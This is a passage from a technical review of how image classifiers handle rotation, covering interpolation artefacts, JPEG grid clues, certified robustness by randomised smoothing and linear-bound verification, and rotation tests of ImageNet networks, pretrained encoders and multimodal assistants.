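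So a digital rotation can replace a physical one if the interpolation is good enough. At 80 and 280 degrees, images rotated with Lanczos or B-spline interpolation were sometimes easier to classify than photographs taken at those angles. Kylberg and Sintorn suggest this is because each photograph has its own sensor noise, whereas all the digital copies share the noise of one original. Both angles are also close to multiples of 90 degrees, where interpolation degrades the image least.

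Adding a second orientation to the training data greatly reduced the differences between the interpolation rules. The reduction persisted when Kylberg and Sintorn halved the number of samples per orientation, so it came from the variety of angles rather than more data. Random rotations in training had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, narrowing the canonicalised network's gap between nearest neighbour and bicubic from 40 points to 10.

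These descriptors are an extreme case because they read blocks of three by three pixels, where interpolation does the most harm. Kylberg and Sintorn found that its effects were less prominent when they compared pixels two apart. A network that recognises a car by its outline should be affected less. Kylberg offers the camera-rotated and software-rotated textures for download in *Kylberg Sintorn Rotation dataset*, so the comparison could be repeated with a modern network.

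### Photographs turned back to upright

The best evidence on resampling for neural networks and everyday photographs comes from a study designed for another purpose. In *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023) trained a small add-on network to estimate an image's rotation to the nearest degree. Software then turns the image back, and an unchanged classifier labels it. This is canonicalisation with a learned rule that, unlike the gradient rule, is meant to restore the image's true upright orientation.

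Every image in training and testing had its corners blackened, leaving a centred circle, so that no border would reveal the rotation. The tests covered 360 degrees in two-degree steps. A ResNet-50 trained on upright ImageNet photographs scored 76.8 per cent on upright images and 53.7 on average over all angles. Training on random rotations instead gave 67.3. With the angle correction, the upright-trained network scored 75.5.

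The corrected images had been interpolated twice, once to rotate them for the test and once to rotate them back, and the classifier had not trained on rotated images. It still lost only 1.3 points, including any loss from errors in the estimated angle. Unless blur harms a tilted picture much more than an upright one, nearly all of the 23 points that the uncorrected network lost came from the orientation and very little from resampling.

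Results on Stanford Cars, a dataset in which almost every car is upright, lead to the same conclusion. Rotation lowered average accuracy from 86.7 to 16.5 per cent, and the correction raised it to 79.6 per cent.

These are averages, and the worst case may look different. Yang and colleagues rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and then undid the change in software. Worst-case accuracy was 38 points lower than when they avoided the second transformation. Resampling therefore matters little for average accuracy on large photographs but much more for worst-case accuracy on small ones.

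Tuggener and colleagues also checked that their system was not just detecting traces left by the rotation software. They turned printed pictures by hand in steps of 30 degrees and photographed them. The ResNet-50 with angle correction scored 0.96 out of 1.

Another way to avoid resampling is to render a new image for each pose of a three-dimensional model. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) did this with the classifier Inception-v3 and found that rotating an object by only 8.02 degrees could cause an error. But some of its rotations reveal another side of the object, which is harder for a classifier to handle than a tilted camera. Inception-v3 is also long out of date.

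### Traces in the file

Digital rotation can also make a test too easy. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and leaves a faint grid along their edges. When software rotates the image, the grid rotates with it, as Woehrer (2026) explains in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*. A network can read the angle from the grid, up to a multiple of 90 degrees, whatever the picture shows. A photograph taken with a tilted camera lacks this clue because the camera compresses the image after capturing it, so the blocks stay aligned with the frame.

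Woehrer trained networks to estimate the angle of photographs from COCO, a large public collection. Networks that chose among 360 one-degree classes learned to use the pixel grid, while those that predicted the angle as a continuous value largely did not. To prevent networks from using the grid, Woehrer saved each rotated image as a JPEG again, at a random quality, and chose the interpolation rule at random. Under these conditions, the best network had a mean error of 3.76 degrees, compared with 6.09 for the best earlier model on the same images.

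Any network trained on rotated JPEG photographs could have used the same clue, including the angle detector of Tuggener and colleagues. Their results on photographed prints suggest that the detector did not depend on it. Even if it did, the classifier's score on the corrected images would still show that two interpolations do little harm. It is unknown whether ordinary classifiers trained with random rotations use the grid, because Woehrer tested only angle estimation.

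Rotating an image file by 90 degrees keeps its pixel values intact, but the result can still differ from a photograph taken with a rotated camera. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) trained a network to identify which of 27 cameras had taken a picture. The network lost accuracy when the test images were rotated by 90 degrees, because it had learned to use directional traces in the stored files. After training on random quarter turns, it scored 93.2 per cent and also worked on rotated images. Camera identification depends on such traces, so the effect on object recognition is probably much smaller.

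### What a fair test reports

A report of a rotation test should name the interpolation rule used in training and in testing, and the software that applied it. Ideally, it should also give results under a second rule. If accuracy changes by 20 points between the two, as it did for several of the CIFAR-10 networks, the result reflects the software as much as the classifier. A rule such as Lanczos comes closest to producing the image that a rotated camera would capture.

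The border needs the same care. A circular mask hides the same parts of the frame at every angle, but it covers 21 per cent of a square image. Clean accuracy therefore has to be measured with the mask on, and preferably the network should train with it too. Woehrer instead crops to the largest upright rectangle that fits inside the rotated picture. This avoids black areas, but it keeps only half the area of a square image turned by 45 degrees. Enlarging that crop to the usual input size makes objects look 1.41 times as large, which could itself cause a classifier to fail. If a test uses neither a mask nor a crop, its description should include how the software filled the corners.

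Resolution here means the size of the image when it is rotated, which may differ from the size the network receives. Bilinear interpolation at half-pixel positions can remove 29 per cent of the contrast of fine stripes. The same stripes lose only 2 per cent if the software rotates an original four times as wide and then shrinks it. This order is therefore closer to what a camera does. Rotating a larger original isn't possible with CIFAR-10, whose stored images are only 32 pixels wide.

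The step between test angles matters most when measuring worst-case accuracy, and the same step tests a large image more coarsely than a small one. Studies should report average accuracy as well, because resampling can affect the two measures very differently.

Two simple controls help identify the cause of the errors. Rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees need no interpolation, so reporting accuracy at these angles separately shows how the classifier handles unfamiliar orientations without it. Rotating each image by the test angle and back restores the orientation but keeps the blur and lost corners, and it interpolates the image twice instead of once. If a network labels these restored images correctly but fails on the rotated ones, blur and lost corners are unlikely to be the main cause.

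## Certificates: what can be guaranteed for a range of angles

A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same at every angle in a stated range. An attack that finds no failure doesn't prove this, because the classifier may still fail at an untested angle. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under attack.

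Researchers obtain certificates in two ways. Randomised smoothing takes the classifier's most common prediction over many randomly changed copies of the image. Deterministic verification calculates limits on every pixel's value and propagates them through the network.

### The vote and its radius

Fischer and colleagues build a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To label an image, g rotates it by many random angles, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Engstrom's voting defence worked much the same way, but without a guarantee.

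Suppose the winning label has at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label has at most p_B. If rotations composed exactly, g would keep its label when someone rotated the image beforehand by any angle up to

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so r is 38 degrees.

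The formula assumes the worst case. A first rotation shifts the bell curve of angles, and this reduces the share of correct votes most if f is right at every angle below some threshold and wrong at every angle above it. With 90 per cent of the votes correct before the shift, the threshold is at 1.28 × 30 = 38 degrees. A shift of 30 degrees still leaves at least 61 per cent of the votes correct, but a shift of 38 degrees may leave only half.

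The software estimates the shares from a limited number of votes. If all 200 votes agree, the true share is at least 97.3 per cent with 99.6 per cent confidence, so the software can certify a radius of at most just under 58 degrees when σ is 30. With 50 votes, the maximum is just under 38 degrees, and a certificate for 30 degrees allows only one dissenting vote.

### Allowing for interpolation

Interpolated rotations do not compose, so for them the radius is only an estimate.

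Fischer and colleagues tested how often the estimate fails. They computed the radius for 30 CIFAR-10 images, using a network without special training, and tried random rotations within that radius. For 14 of the images, at least one rotation changed the label. When they blackened everything outside a central circle and retrained the network on such images, the number fell to 10. They then replaced each pair of rotations with a single rotation by the total angle, and all 10 failures disappeared. The network and the angles had not changed, so the second interpolation had caused these failures.

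Their repair is to bound the mismatch between rotating twice and rotating once, and to make the inner classifier insensitive to it. Let T_β be an interpolated rotation by β. For an image x, the number E is an upper limit on

‖T_β(T_γ x) − T_{β+γ} x‖,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the earlier three-by-three image and two turns of 45 degrees, the mismatch is at least 0.62.

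If f keeps its label under any change of size up to E, it gives the same answer whether the software has rotated the image once or twice, so the radius formula is valid again. The bound E may still fail for a small fraction of the random angles, so the method subtracts that fraction from p_A and adds it to p_B.

To make f this stable, Fischer and colleagues smooth it too, by adding random noise to the pixels instead of rotating the image by random angles. A 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gives the same formula for this case, with σ as the strength of the noise and r as a distance between images. On CIFAR-10, E is 0.55 and σ is 0.3, so a rotated copy counts as a vote only if f gives the same label to at least 97 per cent of its noisy versions. To certify one image, they used 200 rotations and 15,000 noisy versions of each, and classifying these three million images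 took nearly six minutes.

E is this small only because the software first masks each image to a circle and blurs it slightly. With both steps, the largest mismatch observed on CIFAR-10 was 0.51. Without the blur it was 2.66, without the mask 6.08, and without either 18.17. Leaving out the mask had an even larger effect on ImageNet, where it raised the largest mismatch from 0.91 to 70.66. Nearly all of the mismatch therefore comes from the corners and fine detail.

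### Originals and rotated copies

On a test set, the researcher has the original image and wants to prove that all its rotated versions get the same label. A deployed classifier may receive an image that someone has already rotated, and the task is then to prove that the unseen original would get the same label.

The two tasks are equivalent for pixel noise, because the distance between the original and the noisy image is the same in both directions. They differ for rotation, because rotating the copy back does not restore the original. E has to hold for the original, so the software must account for every image that could have produced the rotated copy.

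It does this by working out a range of possible values for each original pixel. In an example adapted from Fischer and colleagues, the rotation is between 23 and 26 degrees, and one pixel of the rotated image has the value 0.90. At every angle in that range, one original pixel has a weight of at least 0.37 in the interpolation that produces this value. The other three pixels have a combined weight of at most 0.63 and values of at most 1, so the original pixel must be at least (0.90 − 0.63)/0.37 = 0.73.

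Other rotated pixels narrow the range further, and the software can repeat the calculation with the narrowed ranges. It also splits the possible angles into small intervals. If the constraints for an interval contradict each other, no original image could have produced the rotated copy at those angles, so the software discards the interval.

The method works for digits. Fischer and colleagues attacked 1,000 MNIST images with rotations of up to 10 degrees. The smoothed classifier labelled 82 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and for 81 per cent the software proved that the original had the same label. On ImageNet photographs, the ranges are so wide that the method puts E at about 40, but the inner classifier can handle at most about 2.

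A method that needs less computation chooses one E from the training images, large enough to cover nearly all images of the same kind. The guarantee for a new image then holds only with the probability that E covers it. With this method, Fischer and colleagues certified 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 30 degrees.

### How much the vote can certify

The first published results contained an implementation error. The table gives corrected figures for the method with one E per dataset. All but E itself are percentages, and "base network" is the accuracy of the underlying network without voting:

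| Test set | E | Images covered by E | Base network | Certified at 0° | Certified at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99 | 98 | 89 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 votes | 0.55 | 99 | 56 | 31 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 votes | 0.55 | 99 | 56 | 32 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75 | 38 | 30 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97 | 38 | 23 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99 | 38 | 16 | 6 |

The ImageNet certificates are weaker than those for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For those two datasets, Fischer and colleagues used software to bound the mismatch over the attacker's whole range of angles. This took too long on ImageNet's large photographs, so they used the largest mismatch among ten random rotations of each image. The true maximum could lie at an angle they did not try. They acknowledge that the ImageNet certificates formally hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random.

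Certification greatly reduces accuracy even on unrotated images. In the same study, networks with ordinary training scored 91 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 76 per cent on ImageNet, while the base networks, which had trained on noise and rotations, scored 56 and 38 per cent. Allowing for interpolation also reduces certified accuracy. The first two ImageNet rows differ only in E, and certified accuracy at 0 degrees falls from 30 per cent in the first to 23 per cent in the second.

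On a version of ImageNet with only ten classes, the same method certified 50 per cent of images at 30 degrees with E at 1.35, so image size is not the main obstacle. However, E was again only estimated by sampling.

If the originals are available, the software can compute a separate, usually lower E for each image. With these separate values, certified accuracy at 30 degrees was 90 per cent on MNIST and 22 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 50 votes. On ImageNet it was 11 per cent with 50 votes and 16 per cent with 200, again with a sampled E.

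Even without any allowance for interpolation, the vote is a useful defence. An attack that kept the worst of 100 random rotations reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 26 per cent accuracy, while the smoothed version scored 85 per cent on the same rotated images. But those angles were chosen to fool the ordinary network, so a search aimed at the vote would probably have lowered the smoothed version's accuracy further.

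### Smoothing without a second rotation

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoid the composition problem by voting over pixel noise alone, so every image they consider has been rotated only once. They rotate the original by many sampled angles and calculate, for each result, how large a change the vote can withstand. They then bound the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. If the vote withstands changes of up to 0.5 and no image is more than 0.4 from a sampled one, the label is the same throughout the range.

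This resembles the earlier idea of testing a grid of angles and bounding how fast the scores can change between them. But here the bound applies to the image and follows from the interpolation formula, which avoids the difficulty of calculating a bound for the network.

Li and colleagues used this method to certify 30.4 per cent of ImageNet images for all rotations within 30 degrees, whereas the ImageNet figures above do not cover every angle in the range. The method requires the original image, so it does not certify an input that someone has already rotated.

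Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation and smooth inside that network. Their method also handles changes with no simple formula, such as several kinds of blur. The proof applies to the imitation, so they reduce the certified radius in proportion to the largest error the imitation makes. For rotation, this was slightly less effective than *TSS*. Their comparison includes DeepG, a deterministic method, and gives certified accuracy in per cent:

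| Method | MNIST, 50° | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-100, 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 97.4 | 70.6 | 36.7 |
| Hao and colleagues | 95.7 | 65.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepG | at most 85.8 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Fischer and colleagues | at most 76 | at most 34 | at most 18 |

The figures in the last row are slightly too low. The corrected figures, which use a separate E for each image, are 82 per cent on MNIST and 37 per cent on CIFAR-10.

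Hao and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with a gradient search over rotations, and it scored 68.4 per cent. Its true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the certified 65.6 per cent and 68.4 per cent. An ordinary network scored 65.4 per cent under the same attack, but it has no certificate to limit how much a better search could lower its accuracy. Engstrom's experiments showed that gradient search is weak at finding the rotations that cause errors.

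### One pixel between two lines

Smoothing certifies the vote, and its proofs hold only with high confidence because they rely on random samples. Deterministic verification instead certifies the original network, with no sampling error. Most recent work of this kind builds on DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepG in detail.

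As the angle θ changes, the value of each pixel in the rotated image follows a curve. DeepG encloses this curve between two straight lines. For example, when the earlier black image with a single white pixel at (3, −1) turns from 34 to 40 degrees, the value of the output pixel at (3, 1) rises to 1 and then falls. It reaches 1 at 36.87 degrees, where the output pixel's source point lands exactly on the white pixel.

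DeepG first samples some angles. At 34, 36, 38 and 40 degrees, the pixel's value is 0.809, 0.940, 0.922 and 0.788. The upper line has to lie on or above all four points and as close to them as possible on average, so it passes through the middle two. The lower line passes through the outer two.

These lines are correct at the samples but not necessarily between them. At 36.87 degrees, the upper line is at 0.932, but the pixel's value is 1. To correct this, DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between the line and the pixel's value can change. The pixel's value changes by at most 0.070 per degree and the line by 0.009, so the gap changes by less than 0.08 per degree.

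The software now divides the range into six one-degree intervals and computes the gap at each midpoint. The lowest gap is −0.039, at 36.5 degrees. Every angle is within half a degree of a midpoint, so the gap is never below −0.039 − 0.5 × 0.08 = −0.079. Raising the line by 0.079 puts it above the pixel's value at every angle. The lower line was already correct, but the same calculation moves it down by 0.009.

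| Angle | 34° | 36° | 36.87° | 38° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper line, corrected | 1.037 | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| Pixel | 0.809 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.788 |
| Lower line, corrected | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.786 | 0.779 |

The lines now hold at every angle in the range, but they are loose. At 34 degrees, where the true value is 0.809, they allow any value from 0.800 to 1, the maximum for a pixel. Smaller intervals of θ would tighten them, because a shorter piece of the curve is closer to a straight line.

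### From pixels to labels

Together, the lines for all pixels define a set of images that contains every rotated image in the range, along with many images that no rotation produces. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives every image in this set the correct label.

The method carries the lines through the network one layer at a time. A filter computes a weighted sum, so the upper limit of its output combines the pixels' upper lines where the weights are positive with their lower lines where the weights are negative. The result is also a line in θ.

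Bounding pixel values with lines that change with the angle preserves information that fixed limits would lose. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both brighten from 0.2 to 0.8 as the image turns, and each stays within 0.02 of the same rising line. Their difference is then at most 0.04. With only fixed limits of 0.18 and 0.82 for each pixel, the verifier would have to allow a difference of 0.64, enough to look like a strong edge.

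A ReLU is not linear over a range of inputs that includes both negative and positive values. The verifier therefore encloses it between straight lines too, a step called linear relaxation, which loosens the bounds at every such layer. It then subtracts the highest possible score of each other class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. If every difference is positive, the classifier gives the correct label at every angle in the range.

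An image may be robust even if certification fails, because slack alone can cause the failure. Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on 100 MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. DeepG certified 86 digits when the range was split into 6-degree intervals, and 98 when it was split into 1-degree intervals. Those 98 were all the digits the network had classified correctly. The network was the same in both runs, so the 12 extra digits were already robust when the 6-degree intervals failed to certify them.

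### Tighter and faster enclosures

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side of the curve, usually two. In the example above, one upper line could pass through the samples at 34 and 36 degrees and another through those at 38 and 40. The upper limit at each angle is the lower of the two lines, which follows the peak closely. The smallest correction that makes this limit valid falls from 0.068 to 0.003.

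For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, this method certified 92.9 per cent of the images that the network classified correctly, compared with 87.8 per cent for DeepG. The extra lines account for less than half of the gain, since Batten and colleagues' more exact verifier certified 90.8 per cent with a single line on each side.

The advantage is larger when the verifier handles the whole range of angles at once. On a small convolutional network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, using two lines raised the share of images certified from 20 to 48 per cent. For most of the remaining images, the verifier reached the 30-minute time limit without an answer.

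Even a reported counterexample may not be a real failure. On a two-layer network with rotations of up to 5 degrees, the verifier reached a decision on all 50 images. With single lines, it certified 26 per cent and reported counterexamples for 74 per cent. With two lines, it certified 28 per cent and reported counterexamples for 72 per cent. At least one image therefore had a counterexample with single lines but was certified with two. Because both enclosures contain every true rotation, that counterexample must be an image that no rotation produces.

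Super-DeepG, the tool that Cohen and colleagues released in April 2026, keeps DeepG's single lines and computes them much faster. DeepG calls an optimisation program for every pixel. Super-DeepG instead tries each sampled point in turn, finds the best slope through it with a simple formula and keeps the best line overall. This works because the best line always touches at least one sampled point, since otherwise it could be moved closer to all of them. Super-DeepG also checks all the midpoints in one pass, whereas DeepG refines its intervals step by step. A graphics processor (GPU) can do these calculations for all pixels at once.

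For the 98 certified MNIST digits, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40, a factor of 526. Of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network classified 74 correctly, and both tools certified 65 for rotations of up to 10 degrees. The time per image fell from about 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds. These comparisons are between a GPU and an older CPU, so the speedups reflect the hardware as well as the method.

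Super-DeepG's speed makes narrow intervals practical. With 6-degree intervals, it certified 86 of the 100 digits, while the piecewise-linear method certified 91. With 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98 and was still much faster than the piecewise-linear method with 6-degree intervals.

Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs too demanding for DeepG and the piecewise-linear method. Using a network with no special training for rotation, it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image and dividing the range into 500 intervals of 0.02 degrees. On another network, trained to be easy to verify, it certified 13.0 per cent of images, half of the 26.0 per cent that the network classified correctly. *TSS* certified a larger share of full-size ImageNet over a range six times as wide, but its guarantees apply to a smoothed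 classifier and hold with high confidence, not certainty.

### Rolling, pitching and turning the camera

A camera can also tilt up or down (pitch) or turn sideways (yaw), which changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the piecewise-linear method to these movements. Each pixel's source point is a ratio of two expressions in the angle, because distant parts of a scene look smaller. The ratio would become infinite at some angle, but in the paper's tests that angle was at least 72 degrees, far outside the range of angles tested.

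Roll, a rotation of the camera about its line of sight, is the same as rotating the picture. The table shows the percentage of cases certified for movements from 0 to 5 degrees, on 100 images from each test set:

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Across all the camera movements tested, 178 traffic-sign cases timed out and remain undecided, so the zeros for traffic signs do not show that a small roll makes the network misclassify every sign. Durand and colleagues still consider the networks fragile, because earlier work had found them vulnerable even to small pixel noise.

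The low figures for the other sets are also partly due to the method, which treated each range as a whole. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 76 per cent for 1 degree of yaw to 25 per cent for 5 degrees and zero for 10 degrees. Splitting the range, as Super-DeepG does, would probably certify more images, but the more exact verifier takes much longer for each interval.

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible. Only 1 per cent of test images had a certificate for rotations of 1 degree, and 16 per cent had one for movements of 10 centimetres.

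### What a certificate covers

Every certificate here covers only the images that a particular formula makes from a stored file, and nearly all assume bilinear interpolation. When Fischer and colleagues switched to bicubic, MNIST results barely changed, but E on CIFAR-10 doubled to 1.10, more than their inner classifier could withstand. The old value of 0.55 covered only 27 per cent of images. A classifier with a bilinear certificate therefore has no guarantee when software rotates the image with a different formula.

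Nearest-neighbour interpolation needs a different proof, because its pixel values jump as the angle changes and no Lipschitz constant limits how fast they change. But a range of angles produces only finitely many different images, so a program can test them all. Fischer and colleagues report that an earlier team did this for rotations of up to 2 degrees on ImageNet, taking 714 seconds per image.

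Certification results also depend on how the border is handled. In tests by Durand and colleagues, filling it with mirrored content instead of black raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for 2.5 degrees of yaw from 34 to 42 per cent. The smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues needs a circular mask, but when they added one to DeepG, the number of CIFAR-10 images it certified fell from 65 to 32 out of 100. Certified accuracies from studies with different borders are therefore not directly comparable.

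A certificate for rotation also does not cover a rotation combined with a shift, which lowered accuracy far more than either alone in Engstrom's attacks. Some deterministic tools can handle such combinations, but each extra parameter multiplies the number of intervals to check. The simple radius formula for smoothing does not apply, because the angles and shifts of two combined transformations do not simply add when one is applied after the other, even on continuous images.

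The proof also depends on its code being correct. The error in Fischer and colleagues' original results went unnoticed until after publication. When Durand and colleagues rebuilt the piecewise-linear method, they corrected its gradients by half a pixel and added angles that its search for the Lipschitz constant had omitted. If that constant is too small, the margin may be too small for the lines to enclose the pixel.

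None of these proofs covers photographs taken by physically rotating a camera, not even those of the camera-motion verifier, which also warps a stored image with bilinear interpolation. Real photographs have no interpolation blur and have their own sensor noise, so they are generally not among the images in the proof. Smoothing could in principle absorb a small difference, because the inner classifier's prediction stays the same under any change of size up to E. But interpolation error alone can be nearly that large. On CIFAR-10, the largest observed mismatch was 0.51 and E was 0.55. Covering the camera's differences as well would require a larger E, which lowers certified accuracy, and a measurement of how far real photographs are from software rotations of the same scene.

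## Observations of recent models and of fields without a fixed upright

Researchers have so far certified rotation robustness only for fairly small networks or a minority of images. They usually test larger models by rotating a whole test set and measuring accuracy at each angle. This doesn't guarantee robustness, but it shows at which angles a model fails.

### ImageNet classifiers around the full circle

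Tuggener and colleagues, whose angle correction helped to separate orientation from resampling, trained eight convolutional networks and a vision transformer on ImageNet. They trained each network once on upright photographs and once on randomly rotated ones, always with the corners masked. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the networks, with the last three columns averaged over the full circle in two-degree steps:

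| Network | Upright test | Trained upright | Trained on rotations | Angle corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 43.3 | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 73.0 | 76.7 |
| EfficientNet-b4 | 71.0 | 48.5 | 61.8 | 69.6 |
| Vision transformer | 69.1 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| Average of all nine | 73.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 71.6 |

The accuracy of the upright-trained networks peaks at 0 degrees and falls symmetrically on both sides. It is lowest at 135 and 225 degrees, so these networks recognise upside-down photographs better than photographs turned 135 degrees, probably because a half turn keeps horizontal lines horizontal and vertical lines vertical. Interpolation, which does not degrade images at 180 degrees, could also lower accuracy at 135 and 225 degrees, but its effect must be small because the networks come within 1.4 points of their upright accuracy on the angle-corrected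 images.

The curve also depends on how varied the training pictures are. On Stanford Cars, where the cars are nearly always level, the networks fail almost completely beyond 20 degrees. On Oxford Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs, average accuracy falls only from 74.1 to 48.3 per cent, perhaps because animals lie down and tilt their heads.

Training on random rotations makes accuracy nearly the same at every angle, but lowers it on upright images. The three ResNets' average accuracy on upright images fell from 74.6 to 67.4 per cent. On rotated images, the transformer gained 4 points, while the convolutional networks gained an average of 15. Tuggener and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers' greater need for training data.

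The module that estimates the correction angle uses the classifier's features from five depths, so the classifier processes each image twice, once to supply these features and once to label the corrected image. The module learns from upright photographs that software has rotated by known angles, so its training needs no manual labels.

The second pass roughly halves the speed, from 474 to 233 images per second for a ResNet-50. Even so, a ResNet-18 with correction needs about a third of the computation of an uncorrected ResNet-152 and is 12 points more accurate on rotated images. Because correction slightly lowers accuracy on upright images, it raises overall accuracy only if enough images are rotated. For the ResNets, the threshold was between 6 and 9 per cent of images, compared with about 30 per cent for training on rotations.

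The module also works for other tasks. Without retraining, it raised a segmentation network's score on rotated photographs from 32.7 to 55.2, close to the 57.6 on upright ones. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the area they cover together. The method assumes that the whole picture has turned, so it cannot help when objects in one picture lie at different angles.

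### Large pretrained encoders

Many current systems add a small classifier to a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two widely used encoder families are OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and Meta's DINO. DINOv2 learned without labels from 142 million images, and the largest DINOv3 model from about 1.7 billion, according to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025).

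That much data does not make an encoder invariant, because people rarely publish sideways photographs. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, call this "photographer's bias" and use it to correct for rotation. Their software makes several rotated copies of the input, for example eight around the circle, and keeps the most typical-looking one. It scores each copy by how clearly CLIP favours one label and how well an image generator, Stable Diffusion, can predict noise added to the picture.

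The method needs no training, and Singhal and colleagues report that it matches or beats earlier canonicalisers trained for the task. But it has to run the image generator several times for each copy. With eight copies spaced 45 degrees apart, the best one can still be tilted by up to 22.5 degrees. The method can also consistently choose the wrong orientation, so that every rotated version of a photograph gets the same incorrect label.

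*What DINO saw* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement because it uses a quarter turn. The study trained a simple segmentation layer on frozen DINOv2 features of upright photographs. At test time, it rotated each photograph by 90 degrees, computed the features and rotated them back before applying the layer. The overlap score fell from 0.762 to 0.456. Flipping the photograph vertically lowered the score to 0.476, but shifting it sideways with wrap-around barely changed the score.

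No interpolation took place, so the encoder caused the whole drop. Vision transformers normally receive a code for each patch's position, but a version without these codes did no better, falling from 0.757 to 0.436. This version treats the patches as an unordered set, so moving them cannot affect it, and its drop must come from the rotated content inside each patch.

Heavy augmentation does not always remove sensitivity to rotation. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained VMamba, a network that reads image patches as sequences, on 100 ImageNet classes with rotations through the full circle. VMamba's accuracy still varied between 85.0 and 86.5 per cent across the four quarter turns, and its upright accuracy was 1.5 points lower than without augmentation. A version with built-in rotation symmetry scored between 88.4 and 88.6 per cent regardless of augmentation.

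Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared the embeddings of upright and rotated characters. For four encoders, the cosine similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then declined. It fell most for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP, which is trained on captions, as CLIP is, and for the encoder inside the assistant Qwen2.5-VL. The characters were black on white, so the new corners created by rotation could blend in with the background. The drop in similarity is not necessarily a fault, because a capital N turned by 90 degrees looks like a Z, and an encoder that has to read text should tell them apart.

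### Recognising an object and naming its rotation

Multimodal assistants, which answer questions about pictures, should identify a dog as a dog at any angle, but they need information about the angle to say that the dog is sideways. A perfectly invariant embedding would contain no such information, so an assistant that relied on it could not tell that the dog was sideways. Failure to name the angle is therefore not evidence that an assistant mislabels rotated objects.

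Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested the second task. They selected photographs whose orientation people can recognise, turned them anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and asked assistants to choose the angle. On the 50 hardest photographs, the percentages of correct answers were:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
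| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| GPT-4o with voting | 86 | 88 | 80 | 86 |

GPT-5 averages 50 per cent over the two sideways positions, the score it would get if it always detected that a picture was on its side and then picked the direction at random. GPT-4o strongly favours "anticlockwise". When it had only to choose between the two directions, it gave that answer for 248 of 300 anticlockwise turns and 259 of 300 clockwise ones.

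The voting in the last row relies on quarter turns composing exactly. Software turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks GPT-4o for the orientation of each version and subtracts the added turn from each answer. For example, a further 90 degrees makes a picture at 270 degrees upright, so GPT-4o correctly answers 0, and subtracting 90 gives 270 (modulo 360). One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o recognises both orientations well, so the majority is usually right. The method takes four questions per picture and assumes that the picture has only four possible orientations.

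Niu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task, using 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80 per cent, but whenever it improved at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa.

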